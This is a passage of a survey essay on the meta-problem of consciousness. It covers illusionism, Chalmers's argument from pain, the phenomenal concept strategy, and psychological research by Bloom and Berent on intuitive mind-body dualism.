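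The other leading illusionists emphasize different points. Dennett compares reports of experience to a tribe's reports of a forest god called Feenoman. Anthropologists can record everything the believers say about Feenoman, and study how the belief affects their lives, without concluding that he exists. Pereboom presents his account of introspection only as an open possibility. He suggests that it sounds less credible than a similar claim about colour because we cannot check introspection from another angle or with an instrument. Kammerer emphasizes that the illusion persists. Some materialists of the 1960s treated belief in experience as a bad theory that people could drop, but he expects experience to go on seeming real even to convinced illusionists.

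### How there can be an illusion with no experience in it

An obvious objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. If it seems to someone that she is having a greenish experience, then surely she is having one. The philosopher John Searle wrote that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. If it means that she has an inner experience with a greenish feel, Searle is trivially right. Illusionists mean that she represents herself as having one, which she can do without having it. The tomato-picking robot's model, for example, might represent the robot as standing in a simple relation to a simple quality, although the robot's circuits contain neither. The illusion also doesn't require an inner observer. Once the brain has produced the false representation, many unintelligent subsystems share the work of reacting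 to it, and only the person as a whole is under the illusion.

Chalmers agrees that the view is coherent. People tend to think that their visual experience is detailed right to the edges, and he thinks they are wrong. Their mistake is just a false judgement and does not require a second, fully detailed experience. Strong illusionists apply this explanation to all apparent experiences rather than only some.

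Dennett uses a related finding, change blindness, to attack the notion of phenomenal properties itself. Viewers fail to notice an image repeatedly changing colour when a brief masking stimulus separates the presentations. If the feel of their experience changed each time, they are poor authorities on their own experience. If it changed only when they noticed, experience begins to look like a construction out of judgements. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, thinks philosophers still underestimate arguments like this. But a realist could accept the first option and remain a realist, because someone can be wrong about the details of an experience and still be having it.

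Pereboom expects realists to insist that there is something it is like to undergo the illusion. He would treat this as a further illusion, in which introspection misrepresents its own representations. Frankish considers this reply coherent and sees no infinite regress, since states seem to have a feel only when someone introspects them, and nobody can introspect without limit. But Frankish doubts that illusionists need to posit the further illusion.

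A harder question is how a brain could represent a reddish feel if nothing has ever had one. Frankish suggests that people have a general idea of a simple quality known directly from within, and that they combine it with an ability to recognise a particular sort of sensory state to form thoughts like "that kind of feel". He compares this to a believer at a séance saying "that kind of ectoplasm". He acknowledges that this account is a sketch. The self-models described earlier are attempts to fill it in.

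### The case for the view

Frankish's main argument starts from the premise that a property can affect what a person believes, remembers or says only if her mind represents it. He imagines a creature that has real phenomenal properties but does not represent them, and so could not report, remember or mind its pains. He concludes that our own access to phenomenal properties, if there are any, must depend on representations. These representations can be wrong, and we cannot check them by introspection. Brain scans provide a limited check, and they show nothing that resembles a phenomenal property.

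He then argues that if a property resists physical explanation and is detectable from only one perspective, the simplest hypothesis is that it does not exist. The dualist's evidence then supports illusionism, because the explanatory gap, Mary's apparent discovery and the conceivability of zombies all show how badly experience fits into the physical world, as one would expect of an illusion.

Illusionism also offers an explanation of why pain affects behaviour so much. If physical causes are enough to explain behaviour, a non-physical hurt adds nothing to the explanation. But a mental representation of a terrible feeling can make someone go to the dentist, just as a frightening story can keep a child awake.

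The inference from oddness to illusion is the weaker part, because something can conflict with an accepted theory and still be real. Nineteenth-century astronomers could not reconcile a small drift in Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory, yet the drift was real. But any competent astronomer could measure the drift, whereas nobody can inspect another person's feels. Realists who think that we know our experience directly will also object to the first part, since they deny that all access goes through representations. Frankish answers that direct knowledge would not help anyone think or talk about their experience, because that requires a representation.

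### Strong and weak illusionism

Weak illusionists accept that experience exists but think it lacks some features it seems to have. For example, pain might seem private, simple and indescribable without being any of these. Many physicalists hold a view like this, and Chalmers accepts a mild version because of his views on visual detail.

He argues that it does little for the hard problem, which arises as long as there is something it is like to be us. If a toothache turns out to be a complex physical process, materialism is safe, but the hurting is as unexplained as before. An illusionist who wants to dissolve the problem therefore has to deny that there is anything it is like to have a toothache, or hold that the idea makes no sense, and either position makes her a strong illusionist.

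Frankish reaches the same conclusion by asking what remains of an experience's feel without its privacy, simplicity and similar properties. He calls the remainder "diet qualia". If it is only a physical property that makes people judge that their experience has a feel, it is quasi-phenomenal ("zero qualia"), and weak illusionism becomes strong illusionism. If it is more than that, physicalists have to say what it is and explain it, which Frankish doubts anyone can do.

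One way weak illusionists can answer is to define phenomenal consciousness by its function, perhaps as whatever causes our reports of it. Such a thing surely exists, and explaining it is an easy problem. Chalmers regards this as strong illusionism under another name. He says that our ordinary concept of experience is not functional, since otherwise we would hardly have been so puzzled, and that on this view nothing fits the ordinary concept.

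Another answer, suggested by Pereboom, is that we could revise our notion of phenomenal properties as scientists revised the notion of colour. When they concluded that objects do not have colours of the kind we seem to see, they still called tomatoes red, but took the word to stand for whatever property causes the sensation. Chalmers admits that the choice is partly verbal, but he classes the resulting view as a form of type-B materialism, with that position's usual difficulties. Frankish concedes that physicalists can resist strong illusionism if they accept leaving the explanatory gap unexplained.

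Others dislike the word "illusion". Graziano calls consciousness "a useful caricature of something real and mechanistic", namely attention. Nicholas Humphrey once proposed an explicitly illusionist theory but now calls himself a surrealist, partly because he thinks talk of illusion is bad politics. Frankish replies that a caricature can suit its purpose well and still give people a false belief about their inner lives.

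Chalmers seems right about what it would take to dissolve the hard problem, but a weak illusionist may have a more modest aim, such as explaining why dualism is tempting. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2024) uses "illusionism" on its own to mean only the strong view, as Frankish and Kammerer do.

### The argument from pain

Chalmers thinks strong illusionism is coherent but false, and his argument against it is very short:

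1. There are times when people feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever does.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

He models his argument on G. E. Moore, who pointed to his own hands to prove that there is an external world. The conclusion follows from the premises, so an illusionist has to reject one of them.

She might try the second and say that people do feel pain in a functional sense, since they register damage and want it to stop. Chalmers replies that the first premise is obvious in a different sense. The woman with the toothache finds it obvious that her tooth hurts, and he thinks illusionists lose their answer to the hard problem as soon as they grant her that. He advises them to reject the first premise outright, as Dennett did in a 1978 paper on why nobody can make a computer that feels pain. In his view, they should say that her brain registers the state of her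 tooth, evaluates it negatively and prepares to change it, and that a misleading introspective model represents all this as a feeling.

The illusionist will object that the first premise assumes the point in dispute. Chalmers answers that the premise was obvious before anyone did any philosophy, and that it remains more obvious than the theories that lead people to illusionism. The illusionist can agree that it is obvious, as her theory predicts people will find it, and still say that it is false. Chalmers accepts the prediction, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious that they do. She does not count that as evidence. He says that if she were right, being him would be nothing like *this*. She replies that if "this" means how being him seems, then being him is nothing like this, and if it means how being him really is, then being him is like this but not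 as it seems.

At this point, neither the illusionist nor the realist has an argument that the other would accept. Chalmers admits that the illusionist's side of the exchange is more interesting and that the realist's side amounts to stamping one's foot, but he still thinks the realist is right.

Kammerer tries to break the deadlock in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) by arguing that realists cannot claim the kind of support their first premise needs without begging the question. *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism* (2022), a reply on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, likens this argument to David Hume's attack on arithmetic. Hume observed that merchants do not fully trust their own sums, then added a doubt about how well they judge their reliability, then a doubt about that judgment, and so on until no confidence remained. According to the post, both arguments fail for similar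 reasons. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, puts the burden on the realist instead, asking what could justify her continued confidence once science has explained all her intuitions in topic-neutral terms.

Recent critics have returned to the obviousness of experience. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, asks what first-person reports could be evidence of if our sense that there is more to red than its functions is not evidence. Dennett's anthropologists suggest that such reports could be evidence of what people believe, just as reports about Feenoman are good evidence of what the tribe believes. Love also objects that illusionism requires us to deny our "most direct and certain access to anything". This repeats the first premise, and an illusionist will respond to it as before. The argument from pain succeeds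 only if people know their pain in some way that does not depend on a fallible representation.

### Why illusionism is so hard to believe

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads pointing in or out make two equal lines look unequal. Anyone who measures the lines can accept that they are equal, even though they still look different. Hardly anyone can accept in the same way that the felt quality of their pain is an illusion. Philosophers have called illusionism "crazy", "absurd" and "obviously false". The resistance problem is to explain why people resist illusionism so much more than other claims that something is an illusion. Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, argues that the illusionist theories available at the time could not solve it.

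Confidence alone does not explain why it is harder to imagine being under an illusion about experience than about other things. A woman may be as sure as she can be that she has two hands and still find it easy to imagine that she is hallucinating them. She will find it much harder to imagine that everything seems to her exactly as if she were in pain when she is not. Kammerer's *The illusion of conscious experience* distinguishes this kind of illusion from ordinary mistakes about experience. A blindfolded student, about to join a fraternity, hears that a razor will cut his throat. Someone puts an icicle against his neck, and he judges that he is in pain before realising that he only feels cold. People easily understand this mistake because the student has an experience and misjudges which one it is. It is much harder to suppose that for a moment everything appeared to him just as it does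 in pain, without his being in pain.

In his first solution, from 2016, Kammerer traces the difficulty to the everyday concept of illusion. He suggests that people have an innate theory of mind, a set of assumptions about how minds work. According to this theory, someone under an illusion is affected just as she would be if she were perceiving correctly, except that the thing she seems to perceive is missing. This works for a tomato, since she can have the same experience with no tomato in front of her. It leads to a contradiction for pain, because to be affected just as she would be in correctly perceiving her own pain, she would have to be in pain, and yet the pain is supposed to be missing. The contradiction goes away if "illusion" means only a false introspective representation that persists whatever one believes, but people do not naturally think with this technical notion.

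Chalmers accepts that this explains some of the resistance, since people do argue in this way that illusionism is incoherent. But he objects that people are equally resistant to claims that do not use the concept of illusion, such as the claim that they have no conscious experiences.

According to the later theory in *The illusion of conscious experience*, people implicitly make a more general assumption, that a thing appears to someone when she is in the possible inner state that most resembles it. If a red rose appears to Julie, she is in the inner state most like a red rose, which is an experience of a red rose. She could be in that state with no rose present. Now suppose it appears to her that she is having an experience of a red rose. The inner state most like that experience is the experience itself, so she must be having it. It also follows that whenever she has the experience, it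 appears to her that she does. Kammerer thus derives from one assumption two doctrines familiar from Descartes, that introspection cannot be wrong about experience and that it reveals every experience.

He thinks people take the resemblance for granted, but he doesn't believe in it himself. As support, he cites the idea's long history in theories of perception, going back to Aristotle and Epicurus. He also notes that people's everyday beliefs about physics are often wrong too, such as the idea that an inner "impetus" keeps a thrown ball moving.

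Kammerer, in *The meta-problem of consciousness and the evidential approach*, derives this assumption from the need to keep track of evidence. An intelligent creature benefits from knowing what evidence and beliefs it and others have. It should treat the evidence of its senses as independent of its beliefs, or it would lose much of the benefit of having senses. It also needs a way to represent that it has this evidence. If it used another belief, the evidence would no longer seem independent. If it used another sensory state, it would need a way to represent that it had that state too. The simplest solution is to treat each sensory state as evidence for itself, and a mind can do this by taking a state as evidence for whatever it most resembles, which is itself. As a by-product, the mind will treat the evidence for its own experiences as incapable of misleading it. It doesn't treat beliefs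 this way, which may be why they seem less mysterious.

This partly answers Chalmers's objection. A creature that believes it has evidence of this kind will reject the statement that it has no experiences, whether or not anyone mentions illusion. However, Kammerer describes the mechanism as speculative, and neither article contains experimental evidence that people have it.

If the mechanism is innate, resistance to illusionism should not depend much on culture. Frankish notes, following Jay Garfield, that the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu held similar views long before modern science, and suggests that Western incredulity may have more to do with cultural horizons than with consciousness. The two positions are compatible, because people can reach by argument a conclusion they cannot imagine being true. It would be a problem for Kammerer's account if members of some tradition found illusionism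 easy to imagine.

### Whether suffering would still matter

In a 2017 lecture that Chalmers quotes, Galen Strawson called the denial of consciousness "the most remarkable episode in the whole history of ideas". He also objected on moral grounds that if there is no conscious experience, nobody has ever really suffered and no torturer has ever caused anyone pain.

Frankish suspects that people are reluctant to consider illusionism partly because they fear they would lose their sympathy for others if they stopped trusting the intuition that experience is real. He thinks this fear is misconceived, and he later wrote a paper on the subject, *The ethical implications of illusionism* (2024).

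An illusionist can point out that the view leaves much of suffering in place. The woman with the toothache still cannot sleep, can think of little else, dreads the next hour and badly wants the pain to stop. If these are what make her condition bad, the dentist has as much reason to help her as before. The realist's alternative, that pain is bad because of how it feels, also faces a difficulty. If a feel of pain had no effects, so that the person who had it neither noticed nor minded it, it would be hard to say why anyone should hurry to relieve it.

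Someone who thinks that pain is bad because of how it feels will object that the illusionist has kept everything about pain except what makes it bad. Frankish compares everyday talk about how experiences feel to a theatregoer's remark that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking, which makes sense although there was no anguish on the stage. The comparison illustrates the objection, because theatregoers don't try to get help for Lear. The illusionist has to reply that the woman with toothache, unlike the actor, really is desperate for relief, and that this desperation is bad enough even if it doesn't feel like anything in the sense illusionists deny.

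## Physicalist accounts that blame our concepts, not experience

Strong illusionists deny that a toothache has the felt quality that raises the hard problem. Type-B materialists accept that it has this quality, but say that the hurting is a brain process. Many try to explain why this identity is so hard to believe by examining the concepts people use to think about experience.

### Pain and water

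The main reason for thinking that pain is physical comes from its role in causing behaviour, as Sundström (2008) explains in *Is the mystery an illusion?*. The pain in someone's finger makes her put a plaster on it. But there is reason to think that physical events, including the movements of her hands, always have physical causes. It would be strange if the pain and a separate physical cause regularly produced the same movement. If the pain is itself a physical process, the movement has only one cause.

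Physicalists of this kind claim that pain is identical to a brain state, as water is to H2O. It took evidence to discover that water and H2O are the same substance, but because they are, there could not be H2O without water. Philosophers traditionally use "C-fibres firing" as a stand-in for whichever brain state pain turns out to be.

Yet people who accept that water is H2O don't ask why there is water wherever there is H2O, while people who hear that pain is C-fibres firing still want to know why the firing hurts.

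The standard explanation of the difference is that people think of water by description, roughly as the clear liquid that fills rivers and freezes in winter, so they could search a complete physical account of the world for the stuff that fits. They think of pain by how it feels, so they have no description for C-fibres to fit.

Kripke pointed out another difference. When it seems that water might not have been H2O, we are imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water, and such a liquid could exist. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. So the apparent possibility of zombies is harder for materialists to explain away than the apparent possibility of water that isn't H2O.

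Many materialists therefore look for something special about phenomenal concepts, the concepts with which people think about an experience by having or recalling it. Daniel Stoljar named this the phenomenal concept strategy. Chalmers (2006) says in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that its defenders must show that our concepts of experience have some special feature, that this feature explains why we face an explanatory gap, and that a purely physical creature could have it. If they succeeded, they could explain in physical terms why we cannot find a physical explanation of experience, even though they would still lack one.

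### Three proposals about phenomenal concepts

Brian Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A walker in the desert may learn to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist thinks of the same species under its Latin name. The walker recognises the cactus by how it looks to her, which is distinct from the cactus, but in Loar's view we recognise pain by its feel, which is the pain itself.

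This would explain why the physical facts never seem to settle the matter. As *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* grants, someone can work through any physical account and still think that all of it might be true without *this*, meaning a feeling she recognises. That accounts for the explanatory intuition, the zombie intuition and the case of Mary, who cannot recognise the experience of red until she has had it. It does less to explain why experience seems non-physical, since being able to recognise a cactus doesn't make anyone think it isn't a plant. Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, objects that Loar also leaves unexplained why the two concepts should pick out the same thing.

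John Perry and Jenann Ismael compare phenomenal concepts to indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. A traveller who knows the whole railway timetable may not know which train she is on. When she finds out, she learns something that is not in the timetable, but she has not discovered an extra train. Similarly, when Mary sees a tomato she learns "I am in *this* state now", and "this" picks out a brain state that she has already studied.

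It is easy to see how a physical system could have such a concept, and the proposal explains how Mary might learn something without there being a non-physical fact to learn. But Chalmers gives two reasons to think she learns more than this. First, indexical ignorance belongs to one point of view. Chalmers might forget that he is David Chalmers, but nobody else with full knowledge of the world could be ignorant of that fact in the same way. Anybody who has never seen colours, however, can be ignorant of what red is like for Mary. Second, Mary can look inward and discover that *this* state is *such-and-such*, where "such-and-such" expresses what red is like. This is a real discovery, unlike the trivial thought that "this state is this state".

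The indexical proposal also does little to account for the explanatory and metaphysical intuitions. Physics doesn't entail that today is Tuesday, but this doesn't lead anyone to feel that Tuesday is something science can't explain.

Papineau and Katalin Balog have defended the third proposal, that phenomenal concepts work like quotation marks. Just as a sentence about the word "zymurgy" can contain the word itself, a thought about pain has the form "the experience: ___", with a real or imagined pain filling the blank. This accounts well for the knowledge intuitions, because Mary has no experience of red to put in the blank and the zoologist has none of the bat's experiences. It also explains why an experience seems so immediately present to someone who thinks about it.

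Chalmers considers a machine built to this plan, which can embed one of its internal states in a representation that means "that state". If an engineer replaced the state with another that did the same job but had a different intrinsic nature, the machine's knowledge would not change. So the machine has no access to the state's intrinsic nature, the kind of thing Mary seems to discover about red.

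Papineau gave up the quotational version for a different reason. He explains in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that Mary can truly think "I am neither having nor imagining that experience now", which would be impossible if every thought about an experience had to contain it. He now thinks that people reuse the stored patterns with which they perceive things. Someone who has seen a bird can use the same pattern to think about that bird, its species or the experience of seeing it. Which one she is thinking about depends on the kind of information she is disposed to record: a missing claw for the individual bird, a diet of seeds for the species, or going fuzzy when she is tired for the experience. She can also keep the information in a separate file and consult it without imagining anything.

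Mehta, in *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, argues that all such proposals are too narrow. If someone defines goodness as whatever produces the most pleasure, we can still ask whether what produces the most pleasure is really good. This gap looks much like the one about experience, but the concept of goodness is not recognitional, indexical or quotational. Mehta proposes that gaps arise wherever a concept is basic, so that having the concept does not tell us what a thing would have to be to fall under it. This explanation is simpler, but if other basic concepts do not make things seem non-physical, it is harder to explain why pain seems that way.

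### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no proposal about phenomenal concepts can do everything the strategy needs. His argument assumes only that zombies are conceivable, which type-B materialists grant:

1. Take any special feature of our concepts. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack it, or we cannot.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain why we have the feature, for the same reason that they do not explain experience.
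3. If we cannot, then the zombies we conceive of have the feature too.
4. But zombies are not in our position. We have true and well-founded beliefs about our experience, and they do not.
5. So in that case the feature does not explain our position.

He calls accounts with the first problem "thick" and those with the second "thin". Loar's account is thick because it assumes that a state can present its own nature to the person who has it, without saying how a brain state could do that. The indexical account is thin. The quotational account is thin if what fills the blank is just a neural state, and thick if the account assumes from the start that the state is conscious.

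The fourth step is the most disputed. Chalmers defends it by imagining Mary's zombie twin as she leaves the room. She becomes able to sort red things from green ones and perhaps learns that she is in "this state", but there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she cannot learn what it is like. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond the functional one. The zombie who says they are not seems right, although a human who said the same would be wrong.

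Balog disagrees about the zombies. She suggests that their word "consciousness" refers to one of their brain states, so what they say is true. To show how they might know about these states, she describes "Yogis", people who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though these have no feel. Chalmers answers that a Yogi would learn only that "that sort of brain state is that sort of brain state". Once she found out which state triggered her judgements, she would have no further question, while we still regard the nature of our experience of red as an open question. But a zombie would also regard it as open, since it asks every question we ask. So the contrast with the Yogis does not show that zombies are worse placed than we are.

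Other materialists accept that the gap reappears between the brain and our concepts. Chalmers considers this their most reasonable response. Someone who already has good grounds for identifying pain with a brain state can also identify the special feature of our concepts with something physical. But the support for materialism then comes entirely from those grounds, and the theory of concepts adds none.

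Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker reject the link between conceiving and explaining. They argue that even the facts about water don't follow from microphysics by reasoning alone, yet H2O still explains water. Chalmers disputes the example. He adds that if their argument closed the gap between the brain and our concepts, it would also close the original gap between the brain and experience, and a theory of phenomenal concepts would be unnecessary.

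The remaining reply is to accept a thin account and expect it to explain less. Christopher Hill, for example, holds that we think about experience and about the brain with separate mental faculties, so we cannot reason from one to the other. Chalmers agrees that this could explain why our *beliefs* about the two are disconnected, but objects that it leaves out what Mary *knows*, which is where the arguments against physicalism start.

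That is a good objection to using these accounts to defend physicalism. But a zombie makes the same judgements about experience as its human twin, so an account that applies equally to both could still explain those judgements. Chalmers's dilemma therefore doesn't rule out thin accounts as solutions to the meta-problem. He calls this an important strategy, though he thinks it is better suited to materialists who deny any real gap.

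In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell makes a different criticism of the materialists. She describes an agent who has phenomenal concepts and full physical knowledge, and whose mind is wired so that she can immediately work out which experiences go with which physical states. If such an agent is possible, the gap is due to the way human minds are wired. Yetter-Chappell argues that this agent would know these connections without empirical evidence, which type-B materialists say no one could.

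### Why dualism feels true

Papineau uses phenomenal concepts to answer Jackson and Kripke, but he denies that the gap between concepts makes consciousness puzzling. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he points out that the names "Cary Grant" and "Archie Leach" seem to refer directly, without any description, so nobody could deduce from physics that they belong to one man, yet nobody is puzzled that they do. Nineteenth-century chemists identified salt with sodium chloride because the two occurred together and had some of the same causes and effects. The chemists did not feel that anything was missing, even though it took more than a century for anyone to know enough physics to attempt to derive the identity.

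Papineau also finds it unclear what a derivation would explain. We can ask why Mark Twain had two names, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. If pain is a certain kind of neural firing, that already explains why aspirin relieves it. Philosophers disagree about whether experience is the only thing that resists derivation, and Papineau thinks ordinary people are unlikely to be reacting to something so obscure.

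Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, proposes that people, including materialists like himself, don't really believe that pain is neural firing. If someone thinks of pain and the firing as two things, she will naturally ask why they go together. Papineau finds evidence of this "intuition of distinctness" in the way materialists talk. They say that the brain "generates" or "gives rise to" consciousness, as fire gives rise to smoke, but nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. He finds further evidence in the fact that zombies, which are physically identical to us but have no experience, seem possible. If someone asks us to imagine Marilyn Monroe existing without Norma Jeane Baker, we don't know what to imagine, because they are the same person. A materialist who fully believed that pain was neural firing should find the firing without the pain just as baffling, but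 at first it seems possible.

A dualist can accept all this and conclude that people find the two distinct because they are distinct. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* makes a materialist objection, that an identity based only on correlations would explain little more than the timing of our experiences. "Pain is C-fibres firing" does not tell us why they seem private and indescribable, which is what we want to know. Papineau's argument is stronger as an account of where the feeling comes from. It fits the observation in *Explaining the gap intuition* (2012) that people still feel a gap after someone has worked out a concept of consciousness that makes the derivation possible.

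Papineau thinks several causes may work together, including religious upbringing and an inborn tendency to sort the world into minds and mere things. Another possible cause is the mistake Place described, of looking in the brain for the greenness of an experience and failing to find it. People may also assume that thinking about a pain reveals its whole nature, and since it reveals nothing physical, they conclude that the pain isn't physical.

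Andrew Melnyk suggests that the way the brain stores information could make experience seem irreducible. When people learn that two names belong to one person, they merge what they know under each name into a single mental file. If the brain keeps phenomenal concepts in sensory areas and physical concepts in language areas, it may be unable to merge them, and the claim that an experience is a physical state will seem wrong even to someone who accepts the evidence for it. Papineau objects that the concept of redness as a property of surfaces should be in the sensory areas too, yet people do not obviously resist the idea that redness is a way of reflecting light.

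Papineau's longest-held explanation for why experience seems irreducible is that people confuse using an experience with mentioning it. When someone thinks "the experience of red is activity in visual area V4", the first half of the thought usually brings with it an actual or imagined experience of red, and the second half does not. It then seems to her that the second half has left the experience out. But the second half may still refer to the experience without using it, just as a person can mention a scream without screaming. Papineau calls this the antipathetic fallacy, because it makes people refuse to recognise feeling in a part of nature that has it. Loar and Michael Tye have given similar diagnoses.

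Sundström argues that the diagnosis predicts a sense of distinctness in cases where we have none. While looking at the off-white background of his document, he considers whether this experience is the same as his brother's most salient current experience. The first half of the thought comes with an experience of off-white and the second half doesn't, so the diagnosis predicts that he should feel the two must be distinct. He doubts that they are the same, since his brother may be looking at something else or asleep, but he has no sense that they *couldn't* be. In another case, someone thinks of pain once while imagining it and once without imagining anything, and she may find it obvious that she has thought of the same thing twice. The diagnosis also predicts that materialism stops being puzzling whenever we stop imagining the experience, which Sundström doubts.

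Papineau replies that in the case of the brother we may imagine the experience in both halves of the thought without noticing, or perhaps in neither. He would like to see experiments on this. The reply saves the theory, but only by making it hard to tell when the fallacy should occur. The reply would gain some support if neuroscientists who had come to picture red whenever they thought of V4 found the identity easier to believe. Without such evidence, Sundström's objection is strong, though it applies to only one of the causes Papineau proposes.

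### Whether we are missing some knowledge

Papineau thinks we already have the concepts we need to understand how pain could be physical. Other philosophers think we find it puzzling because we lack some of those concepts. In 1974 Nagel compared the materialist to an early Greek philosopher who announces that matter is energy. The statement is true, but neither the speaker nor his audience has any idea how it could be. Nagel hopes radically new concepts will help. Colin McGinn suspects the human mind can't form the right ones.

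In Stoljar's version, we are ignorant of some non-experiential truths that bear on experience. Tom McClelland has applied the appeal to ignorance to the meta-problem. On this view, when we imagine a zombie, we copy only the physical facts we know about. If we have left out the ones that matter, we have not imagined a complete duplicate, and we learn nothing about whether a complete one would feel pain. Mary's textbooks may also leave out facts that matter, since they contain only the kinds of facts we know how to write down.

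This view explains the explanatory and modal intuitions without attributing a fallacy to anyone. It has more trouble with the metaphysical intuition, because not knowing how something could be true is different from feeling that it must be false. It's also hard to see what sort of discovery would help. Mehta notes that the gap remains even if we add a new basic ingredient to the world, as long as we describe it in terms that have nothing to do with experience. A defender of the view can answer that we can't say what truths we have never thought of would explain.

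Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, think we lack only an accepted scientific theory of consciousness. Scientists get from atoms to elephants through many intermediate steps, each of which relies on a theory. Rosenthal and Weisberg expect an explanation of consciousness to work the same way, with psychology providing many of the steps. They think people who believe in a hard problem instead want unaided intuition to show how the brain could produce experience. By that standard, water would pose a hard problem too, because nobody who set aside all chemistry could see how it might be H2O.

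Chalmers claims that someone who knew all the physics and chemistry could work out that H2O is water, but that no amount of neuroscience would let her work out that C-fibre firing hurts. Rosenthal and Weisberg are right that nobody has yet been able to check the claim about neuroscience. But they say little about why the intuition that experience is irreducible is so much stronger than the similar intuition about salt was when chemists also lacked a full theory.

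Their view also implies that the intuition should fade once there is a theory that most people accept, since they compare it to other intuitions that science has consigned to the "dustbin of history". Papineau instead expects it to persist, just as we still feel that the ground is at rest although we know that the Earth is moving.

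## Accounts from everyday psychology, evolution and society

Papineau thinks that an inborn tendency to sort the world into minds and mere things may be one reason dualism feels true. Some psychologists treat this tendency as the main explanation and trace it to the way people make sense of one another. Other accounts focus on what people gain by believing they are more than their bodies, or by telling others they believe it.

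### Objects and agents

The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 2004 that people see minds and bodies as distinct because they use one system to predict what objects will do and another to predict what agents will do. Berent (2023) explains the reasoning in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*. Through the first system, intuitive physics, we expect objects to be solid and to move only when something touches them. Even newborns show surprise if one ball hits another and the second moves only after a delay. Through the second, theory of mind, we work out what others think and want, and explain their actions by their beliefs and desires. When a man reaches for a water bottle, we assume that he believes there is water in it and that this belief made his hand move.

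But his hand is a physical object, so intuitive physics requires something to push it. Bloom suggests that people resolve the conflict by treating the belief as non-physical. The result is intuitive dualism, an untaught tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies.

People could also resolve the conflict by supposing that something physical inside the man moves his hand, as they do with a wind-up toy. A defender of Bloom can answer that intuitive physics is about size, weight and contact, and a belief about water doesn't seem to have any of these.

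Psychologists measure intuitive dualism by asking participants about two imaginary cases. In one, scientists grow an exact replica of a person's body, and participants say which of the person's traits the replica will have. In the other, the person dies, and participants say which traits will survive. A consistent physicalist would expect the replica to have all of the traits and the dead person to have none. People are less confident that the replica will have the person's knowledge and beliefs than that it will have their actions and emotions, such as walking or anger. *Mind-body dualism as social signalling* (Mazor, 2025) describes a version for children by Bruce Hood and colleagues. Five- and six-year-olds accepted that a machine could copy a live hamster, including its broken tooth and the marble in its belly, but were much less willing to say that the copy would have the hamster's memories.

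### Whether mind-reading makes people dualists

If theory of mind helps to produce dualism, people who are worse at reading minds should be less dualist. Accounts based on introspection give no obvious reason to expect this.

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, tested the prediction with Rachel Theodore and another colleague by comparing autistic and non-autistic people, since research suggests that autistic people find it harder to read minds intuitively. The university's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* reports that autistic participants were more likely than non-autistic participants to expect a person's thoughts to carry over to the replica, and that only the non-autistic group expected thoughts to persist in the afterlife.

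Berent then compared men and women, because women do slightly better on average in tests of theory of mind. She gave 240 people a list of 80 traits, half kinds of knowledge or belief and half actions or emotions. The odds that a man would expect knowledge and beliefs to appear in the replica were roughly 2.7 times those for a woman. Men were also less likely to expect traits of either kind to survive death. In a separate test, participants read short stories and quickly judged what a character believed. Men were slower and less accurate, and across the whole sample, people who did better were more dualist (r = 0.24).

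Neither study shows that theory of mind causes dualism, as Berent acknowledges. Autism affects much more than mind-reading, and a correlation of 0.24 means that the test scores account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in dualism. Careless answering could also produce such a correlation, because someone who answers at random will do badly on the stories and get a dualism score near zero. Berent reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by excluding outliers and one plainly inattentive participant. Still, two quite different comparisons came out as Bloom would predict, which counts in his favour.

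### Essence and the case of Mary

Berent adds a second tendency, essentialism, the belief that living things have an innate and unchangeable essence inside their bodies. If someone paints a raccoon to look like a skunk, people say it is still a raccoon, because paint doesn't change its essence. Berent thinks people use the same test to decide whether an event has changed a person deep down.

Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, applies both tendencies to Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room. Knowledge, including Mary's textbook knowledge, seems ethereal to people, while seeing seems bodily because they see with their eyes. So when Mary first sees a red rose, the change seems to reach her essence in a way that learning another fact would not. On this account, seeing red seems important because it seems *more* physical than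 her textbook knowledge. Berent thinks Chalmers's view would predict the opposite, and she ran five experiments to decide between the two accounts.

The first compared Mary with Jack, a billiards champion with a perfect feel for how balls move, who learns to state the laws of motion in a crash course in physics. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how transformative each new experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. They also rated how likely Mary's and Jack's original expertise was to show up, by comparing each of them with a twin who lacked it. The 25 people whose answers Berent analysed found Mary's experience far more transformative than Jack's (d = 1.21, or 1.21 standard deviations). They thought Mary's new experience was more likely to show up in her brain than her earlier expertise, but that Jack's feel for the game was more likely to show up than his new knowledge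 of physics.

Mary and Jack differ in many ways, so the second experiment replaced Jack with Susan, an artist famous for painting red roses who then learns the science of colour. Each of the 57 participants read about one of the two women. Again, those who read about Mary gave much higher ratings for transformation (d = 2.17), and participants thought only Mary's new experience was likely to show up in the brain. Those who rated the experience as more transformative also tended to think it more likely to show up in the brain (r = 0.48).

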